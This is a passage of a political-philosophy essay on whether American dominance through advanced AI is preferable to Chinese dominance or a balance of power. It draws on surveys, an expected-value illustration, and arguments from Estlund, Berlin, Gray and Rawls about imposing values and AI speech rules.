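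There is some evidence that China puts other goals ahead of speed. Graylin describes its AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world. After the US allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required domestic companies to get approval before buying them, and remarks by Lutnick suggested that none had been sold. The government has also publicized court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI and so make the technology less profitable for employers.

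But none of this shows much concern about losing control of AI. Restricting foreign chips helps China's own chipmakers, and protecting jobs helps keep the public content. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) found that neither country trusted the other's motives or wanted to slow down. A regime that frightens its officials may also be slow to hear bad news. A Chinese engineer who saw a model behaving dangerously would have to tell superiors in private and hope they wanted to know, while an American engineer could go to the newspapers.

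This dispute, like the one over safety research, is mainly about how to keep control of AI. The hegemony thesis assumes that the winner has already done so. Under that assumption, the Party's refusal to tolerate rivals is no longer reassuring, because it would be suppressing people rather than AI.

American conduct abroad is a more direct reason for doubt. The same study of atrocities notes that the US backed coups against elected governments in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, contrary to its professed principles. Another commenter, Afterimage, objected that defenders of the US tend to compare the values of ordinary Americans with the behavior of China's leaders. Afterimage expected both governments to take control of AI as it became more powerful, and so thought the relevant comparison was between Trump and Xi. Afterimage thought Americans would clearly be better off if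 America won and slightly favored the US overall, but had trouble imagining a good outcome for people living outside both countries.

Those people are most of humanity. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that they have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. They do seem to distrust China more than the US. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, reports a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most respondents thought China had the more capable AI, but China trailed the US on trust. But someone can trust one country's technology more than another's without wanting either to rule the world.

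### A survey about eternal punishment

Decisive power would be especially frightening in the hands of people who wanted others to suffer. One reader of OscarD's essay argued that this counts against the West, where belief in eternal divine punishment is more common than in China. A researcher replied with survey results in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with about 10–14% of Americans.

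*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* first reported the survey, which was conducted online with 3,082 adults in the US, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The others were that there should be a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

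To count as consistently endorsing one of these statements, a respondent had to agree with it, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say in answer to another question that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. For the statement about creating hell, 11–14% of respondents met these conditions in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The published report gives only ranges for these groups of countries, so the separate figures for China and the US come from the researcher's reply.

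The researchers threw out almost two-thirds of the responses, keeping 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age, and didn't badly contradict themselves about how many people deserve happiness and how many deserve pain. This changed some results a lot. A quarter of the Chinese sample said that at least 58% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever, but after the filtering that figure fell to 10%. The researchers found their main results held up under looser and stricter filters, but that doesn't guarantee that the remaining Chinese answers were as careful as the American ones.

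The researchers recruited their main American and British samples through one online platform and the other four countries' samples through another, so some of the difference between countries could also be a difference between platforms. The samples weren't representative, and translation may have changed the meaning of the questions. The gap is also small for samples of this size. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly over the six countries, each would have about 180, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of five or six points.

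Even if the gap is real, it is weak evidence about which country should dominate. Agreeing with a sentence about hell in a paid survey is very different from creating a hell, and ordinary citizens would not hold the power. It is more worrying that a substantial minority in every country surveyed, including the US, gave such answers, which is a reason to be careful about giving anyone the ability to act on such wishes unopposed.

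### A choice between two futures

Anthropic's May 2026 paper presents two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which China is neck and neck and authoritarian governments set the terms. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes ChinAI, lists seven assumptions in the paper that he considers unfounded, most relevantly that these are the only two possibilities. Ding agrees that AI surveillance is worrying, but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression would take hold around the world if China kept pace. People once expected the internet to make countries democratic, and he thinks expecting Chinese AI to make them authoritarian is the same mistake in reverse. There is also no purely American or purely Chinese AI system to choose between. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese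 model.

Two more objections concern speed. Ding mocks forecasts that always put transformative AI two years away, and notes that Amodei's date had slipped from 2026–2027 to 2028. He also denies that armies would adopt it in weeks. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, adoption took decades. Electricity changed armies slowly, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. A fourth objection is that Chinese businesses are often worse than American ones at using technology. They adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, so equally good models might not give China equal power.

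The remaining three are narrower. Ding questions whether Chinese law would have given the Party first access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos, though he grants the worry has some validity. He doubts that Chinese labs depend on copying American models. He also isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors increases the danger when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is higher.

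A reader who admired Ding's book objected that Ding doesn't take seriously the prospect of very rapid progress, including AI that improves itself. That objection has since become stronger. By the autumn, The Straits Times was reporting that AI systems had begun to improve themselves with minimal human intervention. If AI can redesign an organization, it might also spread faster than electricity did, so Ding's historical comparison is a weak guide to superintelligence.

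But his objection to the two scenarios doesn't depend on slow progress. AI could advance very quickly in both countries and still leave each able to resist the other. Anthropic might answer that a close contest is dangerous. That may be true, but Anthropic would then be comparing American leadership with a dangerous balance of power, and would need to say how dangerous that balance would be.

### Is an autocratic state a threat to others?

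The Current Affairs essay that criticized Amodei makes a different objection, that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, not how it treats other countries. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI. The threat to other countries depends on how aggressive a country is, and a democracy can invade its neighbors while an autocracy leaves its own alone. By that standard the US has a poor record, and the fear of Chinese dominance needs evidence that China wants to dominate.

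Studies of war partly support this argument. The evidence is robust that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are. But as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges, the evidence that democracies are less warlike in general is weak. Being a democracy would therefore be some reason to expect a dominant US to treat Canada well, but much less reason to expect it to treat Iran well.

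The best reply is that a country's past behavior depends partly on how much power it had. China may have fought fewer wars in recent decades because it was weaker, and it might behave very differently if nobody could resist it. Its treatment of Hong Kong and its claim to Taiwan are worrying. Autocrats also have less to lose from a war, since most of the people who die are ordinary citizens, who can't vote them out. These are good reasons to fear a dominant autocracy even if it is peaceful now.

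The reply also applies to the US, which has so far acted in a world with nuclear-armed rivals. One commenter in the LessWrong debate credited the US with mostly letting other countries run their own affairs even when it had extreme military superiority. Another worried that Americans regard their values as universal truths, while a Chinese government might think Confucian ideas were right for China and not care what foreigners believed. If so, the country with the more attractive values might be more likely to impose them on everybody. Neither commenter offered much evidence, and nobody has observed either state with decisive power.

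### How the comparison changes the answer

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose a US that dominates the world and stays democratic is worth 80, a US that dominates and turns autocratic is worth 10, Chinese dominance is worth 15, and a balance of power is worth 60. Let *q* be the chance that a dominant US turns autocratic. The expected value of American dominance is then

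80(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 80 − 70*q*.

American dominance is worth more than Chinese dominance (15) as long as *q* is below 65/70, or about 93%. Someone could think that American democracy would almost certainly collapse and still prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance. But American dominance is worth more than a balance (60) only if *q* is below 20/70, or about 29%. If *q* is 50%, American dominance is worth 45, which is 30 more than Chinese dominance and 15 less than a balance. Arguments about how bad the Party is can lower the value of Chinese dominance, but they don't affect the comparison between American dominance and a balance.

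The US may not know which alternative it faces. If, without American dominance, there is a 20% chance of Chinese dominance and an 80% chance of a balance of power, the alternative is worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 60 = 51, and American dominance is better when *q* is below about 41%. If the chance of Chinese dominance is 50%, the threshold rises to about 61%. It reaches 93% only if Chinese dominance is certain, which is the assumption behind the usual comparison.

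A balance of power could also end in a terrible war, which is the best reason to think 60 is too generous. Supporters of dominance can point out that wars between states were unusually rare in the years after 1990, when the US had no equal. The table shows how the threshold changes with the chance of a terrible war, first if that war is worth 0 and then if it is worth −100.

| Chance of war under a balance | Value of the balance (war = 0) | American dominance is better if *q* is below | Value of the balance (war = −100) | American dominance is better if *q* is below |
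|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 29% | 60 | 29% |
| 10% | 54 | 37% | 44 | 51% |
| 25% | 45 | 50% | 20 | 86% |
| 50% | 30 | 71% | −20 | any value |

Someone who expects a balance of power to end in catastrophe can reasonably prefer American dominance, even if they doubt that American democracy would survive it. Their argument would then depend on the danger of a balance of power, and China's government would matter mainly because it affects that danger.

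The table leaves out the risk that seeking dominance would lead to war. If the attempt had a 10% chance of ending in a war worth 0, seeking dominance would be worth 72 − 63*q*, and it would be better than a peaceful balance only if *q* were below about 19%.

People could also dispute the 80, especially those who would have no vote in the country that ruled them. A Brazilian, for example, might value a dominant and democratic US at 50. She would still prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance unless *q* exceeded about 88%, but she would prefer a peaceful balance to American dominance even if American democracy were certain to last.

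## From "our values are better" to "our values should prevail"

A supporter of American dominance might tell the Brazilian that she would lose less than she fears, because American values are better than the alternatives and everyone would gain if they prevailed. Mateusz observes that advocates of a race tend to take this superiority for granted, or else don't consider which values would be good for other countries. Written out, the argument might go like this:

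1. American values are better than those of America's rivals.
2. The world goes better when better values prevail over worse ones.
3. So the United States should use decisive power to make its values prevail.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. But someone could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because knowing which outcome is better doesn't give you the right to force it on people. It also isn't clear what the first premise means.

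### What are a country's values?

"American values" could mean the principles in the country's founding documents, the average opinion of its citizens, or the policy of its current government. The dispute over birthright citizenship shows how much these can differ.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to recognize the citizenship of children whose mothers were in the country illegally or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or permanent resident. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court struck down the order on June 30, 2026. Five of the nine justices held that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Justice Kavanaugh thought it violated only a statute, which Congress could change. The other three dissented.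 Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, called the ruling "destructive and outrageous", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Blocking Trump Birthright Citizen Attack a 'Real Relief'*.

Public support for birthright citizenship depends on the question. In AP-NORC's *Only a quarter believe that the U.S. is a great place* (2026), a poll of 2,596 adults, 65% supported citizenship for all children born on American soil, whatever the circumstances, but only 49% supported it for children whose parents were in the country illegally. The first group includes the second, so some people apparently endorsed a principle and rejected one of its plainest consequences. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *U.S. public is split on birthright citizenship* found a 50% to 49% split when the parents had immigrated illegally, but 94% support when they had immigrated legally. The Washington Times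 (2026) mentions another survey that found 59% support for the children of noncitizens in general.

So American values on the disputed cases were yes by a single vote, no, or roughly a tie, depending on the definition.

Each definition also has a weakness that matters more if the values are to prevail everywhere. Founding documents need interpreters, and the original Constitution protected slavery. Congress wrote the citizenship clause partly to undo *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that freed slaves and their descendants were not citizens. Public opinion varies with the wording of the poll question. Government policy is the easiest to identify, but it can reverse after an election, and it's hard to see why foreigners should live by it.

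### How much values differ between countries

Most disagreement about values is between people who live in the same country, though people who contrast American values with Chinese ones often picture two populations that want different things. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used a common framework for measuring cultural values, and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. The paper suggests that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies than of the cultures of countries.

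The share depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) used answers from almost 88,000 people in 59 countries to the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to samples of people around the world. A person's country explained 31% of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26% in answers about religion, but only 13% for the economy and 9% for science and technology. Even on sexuality, then, more than two-thirds of the variation was within countries. (Some of that is noise, because people misread questions or answer carelessly, so the true share between countries is probably somewhat higher.)

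Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They used three datasets, the largest covering nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. Across countries, people tended to give high importance to values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence.

There is good evidence on the other side too. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that national averages across 76 countries moved apart on 27 of 40 questions between 1981 and 2022, and most of all on tolerance. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.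 The divergence has slowed since the early surveys, but someone who thinks tolerance is what makes Western values better can fairly say that the difference has grown. The US also looks relatively homogeneous across its regions, according to Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*.

Countries are also easy to tell apart. In *Machine Learning Culture*, researchers trained programs to tell Americans from people in one other country at a time. Across 59 countries, the programs were right 95.5% of the time on average.

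Countries can be distinct even when most of the variation is inside them, because many small differences add up to a recognizable pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of Americans and 40% of people in another country say yes to a question. Country then explains only 4% of the variation in answers, and if you had to guess someone's country from that one answer, you would be right 60% of the time. If you had their answers to 100 such questions, and the answers were independent of each other, you would be right about 98% of the time. But on any one of these questions, 40% of Americans would still side with the majority in the other country, so if "American values" prevailed, they would prevail over those Americans as well as most people in the other country.

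The American and Chinese governments differ far more than their people do, so the best version of the first premise is probably about institutions, such as free elections and a free press, rather than what ordinary people value.

### Who would write the values down?

To give its AI "American values", a US-led project would need somebody to approve a document that states how the AI should behave, which AI companies call a constitution or model specification. Forethought expects that the project's governing board would have the final word by default, including on what unclear passages mean and whether to change the document. In a private project, the chief executive or the largest shareholders might have that authority. In a government project, it would belong to officials, and perhaps in practice to the president who appointed them.

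For example, an AI that processed passport applications would need a rule for whether a baby born in Texas to parents there illegally was a citizen. For seventeen months the president said no, while federal courts blocked him from acting on that answer. Whoever approved the AI's instructions would have had to choose between the president and the courts, and polls would not have settled which to follow.

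Official statements about values in AI depend just as much on who interprets them. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration set out to protect free speech and "American values". It recommended that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who ensure that their models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also wanted the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks, which the agency had published under President Biden in 2023. The official view of which values belonged in the guidance had changed with an election.

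China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer it to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's list of twelve such values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. An American could endorse most of the list. But the rules also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, and the Party decides which content does that.

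The two texts differ in force. The American recommendation covers what the government buys, so a company that disagrees with it can sell to everyone else, and its critics can publish and sue. A Chinese company can't lawfully offer the public a chatbot that ignores the rules. This is an advantage of the American system, but it comes from the limits on the government's power over AI companies, and a government that ran the most powerful AI itself would have removed one of those limits.

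Building an AI in a country doesn't automatically give it that country's values either. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) made language models choose between pairs of outcomes and estimated from their choices how much they valued each outcome. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Few Americans would call that an American value, and it was presumably an accident of training. Forced choices like these can depend heavily on the wording, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is a poor guide to what today's models would do. But it does suggest that an AI built in America can have values very different from American ones.

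### Being right doesn't make you the boss

Suppose the US solved these problems, and its AI did have better values than anyone else's. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund gives the reply that many foreigners would want to make: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing what someone should do doesn't give you the authority to make them do it. Your doctor may be right that you should stop drinking, and you may be a fool to ignore her, but she has no right to lock your wine cabinet.

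Estlund thinks knowledge is relevant to authority. In his view, democracy is justified partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. But he also thinks a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all of them, except those whose objections are unreasonable. "We know best" usually fails this test, since reasonable people disagree about who knows best.

An advocate could object that this gives a veto to bad people, such as a Chinese official who jails dissidents. Perhaps his consent shouldn't be required. But the people subject to American power would also include the dissidents he jailed, along with everybody in Brazil and Indonesia, and it is much harder to call all of their objections unreasonable.

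A better objection is that you don't have to be someone's boss to stop them from doing something terrible. A passerby may pull an attacker off his victim. By the same reasoning, the US might use its power to stop a massacre in a country nobody had authorized it to govern. I think Estlund could accept this. But the passerby may not then choose the attacker's religion or decide how he raises his children, and "our values should prevail" covers much more than stopping massacres.

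"Prevail" could also mean that people abroad freely adopt American values. Estlund's argument is not an objection to that. But persuasion doesn't obviously require decisive power, though it might require a way around censorship.

### Every state can make the same argument

A sincere official in Beijing could endorse the whole argument if "American" were replaced with "Chinese", and an Iranian cleric could do the same with "Iranian". If every state should make its values prevail whenever it believes they are best, then every confident state should try to dominate the rest, and nearly all will fail.

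The natural reply is that the principle applies only to the state whose values really *are* best. This is logically fair, just as self-defense is still a valid plea for the innocent even though guilty people sometimes use it. But a court can judge pleas of self-defense, while each state would have to judge its own case. Suppose ten states have incompatible values and each is 90% sure that its own are the best. At least nine are wrong, so a state that knew only that it was one of the ten should put its chance of being right at 10% or less.

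Americans have more evidence than that. They can read their country's harshest critics, and people from all over the world try to move there. This is real evidence that American values are better than China's. But it is much weaker evidence that they are better than Norway's or Canada's, and decisive American power would extend to those countries too.

Disagreement among informed people is another reason to be less confident. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are normally reliable, but one gets $43 and the other $45. It would be strange for either to stay as confident as before. Other philosophers, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that the one who did the sum correctly has better reason to keep their answer. Even on that view, the disagreement is usually some reason to be less confident.

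Moral questions are harder than calculating a restaurant bill, and even nine experienced judges can disagree about one sentence of their own Constitution. But some disagreement deserves little weight. For example, a governor who gets rich by seizing a minority's land is not a reliable judge of whether persecution is wrong.

Uncertainty also accumulates across a set of values. If a government is 80% sure of its answer to each of ten moral questions, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The government could sensibly act on all ten answers today and still be very foolish to make them all permanent.

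### Some values really are better

None of this requires relativism, the view that values are right or wrong only relative to a culture or a person. An argument for restraint would be of little use to persecuted minorities if it had to deny that a government that doesn't persecute them is better in that respect than one that does. Value pluralists, who think there are many real goods that can conflict, would agree that it is better in that respect.

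This justifies criticizing governments that persecute people, taking in refugees, refusing to sell the persecutors surveillance equipment, and perhaps using force against the worst abuses. It is also a strong reason to keep such a government from gaining decisive power. It doesn't justify spreading everything else Americans believe. Opposition to persecution isn't especially American, since many Norwegians and Costa Ricans share it. Well-informed foreigners are most likely to dispute the more distinctively American positions, such as those on gun ownership or health insurance.

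An advocate might answer that good values are less widely shared than this suggests. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the share was much lower, though still substantial, at 31%. This difference is a serious reason not to give every government an equal say over a superintelligence. But it favors a group of democracies over the world as a whole, and doesn't show that one member of the group should decide for the others.

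### Favoring one's own citizens

Another defense is that the US government should put Americans first because they are its citizens, whether or not their values are better.

David Miller defends this kind of partiality in *On Nationality* (1995), arguing that nations are communities whose members owe each other more than they owe outsiders. If he is right, the US could spend the first profits of superintelligence on Americans and defend its own territory before anyone else's. But Miller also believes that outsiders have basic rights and that other nations have a claim to govern themselves. Similarly, a mother may pay for only her own child's piano lessons, but she may not make the neighbors' child take lessons. Partiality concerns who gets the benefits, so it gives no reason for everyone else to live by American values.

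Every state can claim the same permission to favor its own citizens. This isn't a problem, because they can all use it at once, which would be impossible with a permission to dominate other states.

Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), gives partiality a weaker foundation. He thinks that our special duties to compatriots are general duties to human beings, divided up so that somebody carries them out. A lifeguard watches her own stretch of beach because the system works better that way, even though the swimmers on the next beach matter just as much. If their lifeguard is missing, she has some responsibility for them too. Goodin applies this to refugees, who have no state to protect them. If one state dominated the world, no other government could protect its citizens from it, so on Goodin's view the dominant state would have less excuse for putting its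 own citizens first.

Goodin also points out that a state may do some things *to* its citizens that it may not do to foreigners, such as taxing their income or drafting them into the army. Citizenship can therefore give a government more authority over its own people, but not over foreigners.

### Acting on values that aren't objective

Someone who thinks there are no objective values might find the question of justification irrelevant. They care about freedom and want the future to have a lot of it, and they can want this without believing that freedom is objectively good. I don't see anything incoherent in that.

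The argument that better values should prevail is hard to limit. In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that value is fragile, meaning that a superintelligence that pursued slightly wrong goals hard enough would leave a future with almost nothing of value. People usually apply this idea to AI, but Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to humans too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Given unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life.

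If a small difference in values is reason enough to keep someone else out of power, Americans have reason to keep each other out of power. Taken far enough, this reasoning would let each person trust only themselves, and only as they are today, since reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks part of the problem is imagining that anyone becomes a dictator. People with different values have managed to live together partly because they never had to find out what each would do with total control.

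A commenter on the essay pointed out that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share your values. The commenter doubted that anyone would be better off, even from a selfish point of view, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, although each person in the smaller world would have a larger share of the power.

The survey evidence makes the problem worse for someone who wants specifically American values to prevail. If about 80% of the variation in values is within countries, someone who distrusts foreigners because their values differ has reason to distrust many Americans too.

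Carlsmith concludes that protecting goodness requires some hard power, but not dictatorship. An American who doesn't believe in objective values can accept that, and can defend her country, help its friends, and try to persuade everyone else. But she can't tell the Brazilian that he ought to go along with her, because she has only told him what she wants. And if she wants people to govern themselves, she would have to give that up in Brazil to make her other values prevail there.

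## The objection from value pluralism

Someone who believes in objective values can still object to making one country's values prevail. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) held value pluralism, the view that many things are objectively good, that they conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct for everyone. If this view is true, a state with reasonable values could still do harm by imposing them on the rest of the world.

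### Goods that conflict

Berlin's best-known example is liberty and equality. People have pursued both for centuries, but, as he puts it in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". A society that protects the weak has to restrict the strong. Justice and mercy conflict too, since a judge who always imposes the sentence a crime deserves can't let anyone off out of compassion. Berlin thought the idea of a world containing every good thing was incoherent, so every society has to give up some real goods to get others.

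These choices would be easier if all goods had a common measure. If you could convert freedom and security into units of happiness, the right balance would be whichever produced the most happiness, and a society that chose a different balance would be making a mistake. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin rejects the idea that all values can be graded on one scale, as if people could make moral decisions with a slide rule. Some trade-offs are still plainly bad, such as jailing thousands of people to prevent one theft, but pluralists claim that in some conflicts several rankings are reasonable and none is best.

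Berlin distinguished his pluralism from relativism. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), a passage from the last essay he wrote, he mocks the idea that preferring kindness or concentration camps is like preferring coffee with or without milk. He thought human values were limited in number ("74, or perhaps 122, or 26") and that anyone with enough imagination could understand why other people pursue them. He could even understand how people who were badly misinformed became Nazis, but he thought the Nazis were "wickedly wrong" and that others had to fight them, by war if necessary.

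Pluralism is also different from the fact that people disagree. People can disagree about a question that has one right answer, such as the age of the universe. And everyone in a village might rank piety above freedom, but if pluralism is true, the villagers are still giving up something good. *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* argues that the social divisions that call for toleration have political roots and don't come from the plurality of values. So surveys of how much countries differ can't show whether pluralism is true.

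### From conflicting goods to an objection

The objection to imposing one country's values has four steps:

1. There are many real goods, and no society can have all of them in full.
2. In some conflicts between them, more than one ranking is reasonable.
3. Different societies have built their laws and ways of life around different reasonable rankings, so each has some goods that others have given up.
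4. A state that imposes its own ranking everywhere ends those other ways of life, and some of the goods in them disappear.

So the world loses something of value even if the state's own ranking is as reasonable as any other. This objection differs from Estlund's, which is that being right doesn't give you authority. It also differs from the worry that the state might be mistaken, because it applies even to a state that has made no mistake.

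The last step is the weakest. If two rankings are equally reasonable, replacing one with the other swaps one set of goods for another. A pluralist who denies any common measure can't easily say the new set is worth less.

The pluralist has a better answer when a ranking of values becomes universal. John Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) contrasts a day trader with a contemplative in a monastery, whose lives are both good but can't be combined. If a country with ten monasteries turns one into a trading firm, it is hard to say whether things have become better or worse. If it turns the last one into a trading firm, it loses a whole kind of good life and gains another trading firm. The monks also lose what they had built their lives around. Ordinary foreign influence rarely eliminates a way of life worldwide, but a state with decisive power could.

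A loss can still be worth accepting. The end of slavery destroyed Southern planters' way of life, which had its own manners and leisure, and nobody should want that way of life back. The objection is correct that imposing values involves a loss, but the size of the loss depends on which values a state imposes and which it replaces.

### Hateful speech in two democracies

The United States and Germany both protect free speech, but they treat hateful speech differently. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It held that the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to do so. An American can therefore deny the Holocaust or wave a swastika flag in public. In Germany, publicly denying the Holocaust in a way likely to disturb the peace can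 bring up to five years in prison, as can inciting hatred against an ethnic or religious group. Displaying Nazi symbols can bring up to three years, with exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching.

Each country has good reasons for how it treats hateful speech. The German constitution begins with human dignity, and Germans remember that the Nazis used the freedoms of a democracy to destroy it. Americans remember that officials in the South used libel and breach-of-the-peace laws against the civil rights movement, and they don't want officials deciding which opinions are hateful.

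Each country also pays a price. In 1977 American Nazis planned to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived, and the courts upheld their right to do it. In 2021 police in Hamburg searched a man's home because he had called a local politician a crude name on Twitter. (They were enforcing a law against insults, which is separate from the law on incitement.)

Part of the dispute is about facts. If bans on hateful speech turned out to have no effect on violence, the German position would be weaker. But suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone agreed a ban prevented 50 assaults a year and frightened 5,000 people out of saying something legal and harmless. People could still reasonably disagree about whether the ban was worth it. A pluralist would say there is no correct rate for trading safety against speech.

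Gray insists that something is lost whether or not a country bans racist speech. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he says that laws against racist speech curb speech rather than merely regulate it. A German who supports such laws should admit that they make Germans less free, and an American who opposes them should admit that some people live with more fear and humiliation without them.

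### One rule for every AI system

Suppose a single government controlled all the most capable AI systems and gave them one rule about hateful speech. Under the American rule, an AI would help someone in Dresden write a thousand versions of a leaflet denying the Holocaust. Under the German rule, it would refuse to help someone in Ohio write a leaflet that he has a constitutional right to publish.

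The man in Ohio could still write it himself, and an AI's refusal is less serious than a prison sentence. But if people rely on AI to write, translate, search and choose what they read, the AI's rule could affect what they say more than the law does. The German parliament could then keep or repeal its ban with little effect.

A single rule would also make mistakes harder to correct, since Germans and Americans could no longer compare how their two approaches work. And someone who finds one country's balance unbearable could no longer escape it by moving to the other.

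An AI could follow German rules in Germany and American rules in the US, as websites do when they block material in some countries. This would preserve both arrangements and is clearly better than a single rule, but somebody would still have to decide which countries could have their own rules, and about what. If Iran wanted an AI that refused to criticize clerics, for example, the government that controlled the AI should presumably say no.

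### Living together without agreeing

Gray, a British political philosopher, thinks that liberal toleration has always combined the hope that everyone will eventually agree on the best way of life with the incompatible hope that people can flourish in many different ones. He wants to give up the first hope and seek a *modus vivendi*, terms on which people with different ways of life can coexist. He writes that we need common institutions but "do not need common values in order to live together in peace."

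Gray starts from the fact that rights conflict, and that even a single right can require incompatible things. Since reasonable governments can settle these conflicts differently, no government is an ideal for all the others to copy, not even an ideally liberal one. American and German speech laws fit this argument well.

Gray applies this view to less liberal countries too. The same review quotes him praising Singapore. By his account, Singapore lets everyone practice their religion but forbids missionary work, and it has avoided religious strife better than some liberal countries. An American court would strike down such a ban. But Gray also thinks that there are universal evils and that some governments are thoroughly illegitimate.

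Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, objects that people also disagree about what peaceful coexistence is. A warrior nation might rather fight than coexist, and even moderate groups will disagree about what counts as interference. If the US sent uncensored news into Iran, for example, Americans might call it free speech while Iran's rulers called it an attack. So Gray needs some shared standard, although he criticizes other liberals for relying on one. Mehta (1997), in *Pluralism After Liberalism*, argues that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi would look more like liberalism than Gray supposes. That may be right, but Singapore keeping its ban would still be a different outcome from Washington lifting it.

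Decisive power would also remove one reason for toleration. Gray traces toleration to sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants accepted coexistence partly because neither could wipe out the other. A state that nobody could resist would tolerate other ways of life only if it wanted them to survive.

### Rawls on decent societies

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that liberal democracy was superior to other systems, but he argued against making every country adopt it. His argument doesn't depend on Berlin's pluralism, so people who reject the pluralist objection may still accept it.

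In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asks how a liberal society should treat nonliberal but "decent" societies. A decent society has no aggressive aims. Its laws protect basic human rights and place real moral duties on everyone, and its officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good. It also consults every group within it, allows dissent, and answers objections.

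Rawls imagines a Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims may hold its highest offices, but people of other religions can worship without fear and rise to senior ranks in the army. The government consults bodies that represent each group. Dissent has led to important reforms in women's rights.

Rawls thinks liberal countries should accept Kazanistan as an equal, not merely leave it alone. He argues that treating it with contempt would cause bitterness, that taking part in the public life of one's own culture is a good, and that decent societies can reform themselves. If liberal democracy is better, he says, liberal countries should be confident that a society they respect may come to see its advantages.

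Rawls even opposes liberal governments paying other countries to become more liberal, though he allows private citizens to raise money for this. His position is in tension with Amodei's entente strategy. On Rawls's view, a coalition of democracies could trade and argue with Kazanistan, but shouldn't offer it medicines as a reward for changing its constitution.

Rawls's tolerance has firm limits. A decent society must protect people's lives, including their means of subsistence, and keep them free from slavery and forced labor. It must also allow personal property and some freedom of religion and thought, and treat similar cases alike under the law. Rawls calls states that violate such rights "outlaw states", and he would allow sanctions against them and, in grave cases, military intervention. China's government doesn't qualify as decent while it persecutes Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Rawls's view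 therefore gives the US good reasons to oppose that persecution, but no reason to remake countries that meet his requirements for decency.

Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, rejects Rawls's claim that a country like Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for. A related worry is that Rawls treats countries as equals even when they don't treat all their own people as equals. Rawls replies that we can treat the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. But it is much easier to leave a church than a country, so the comparison may not justify barring a Christian in Kazanistan from becoming a senior judge.

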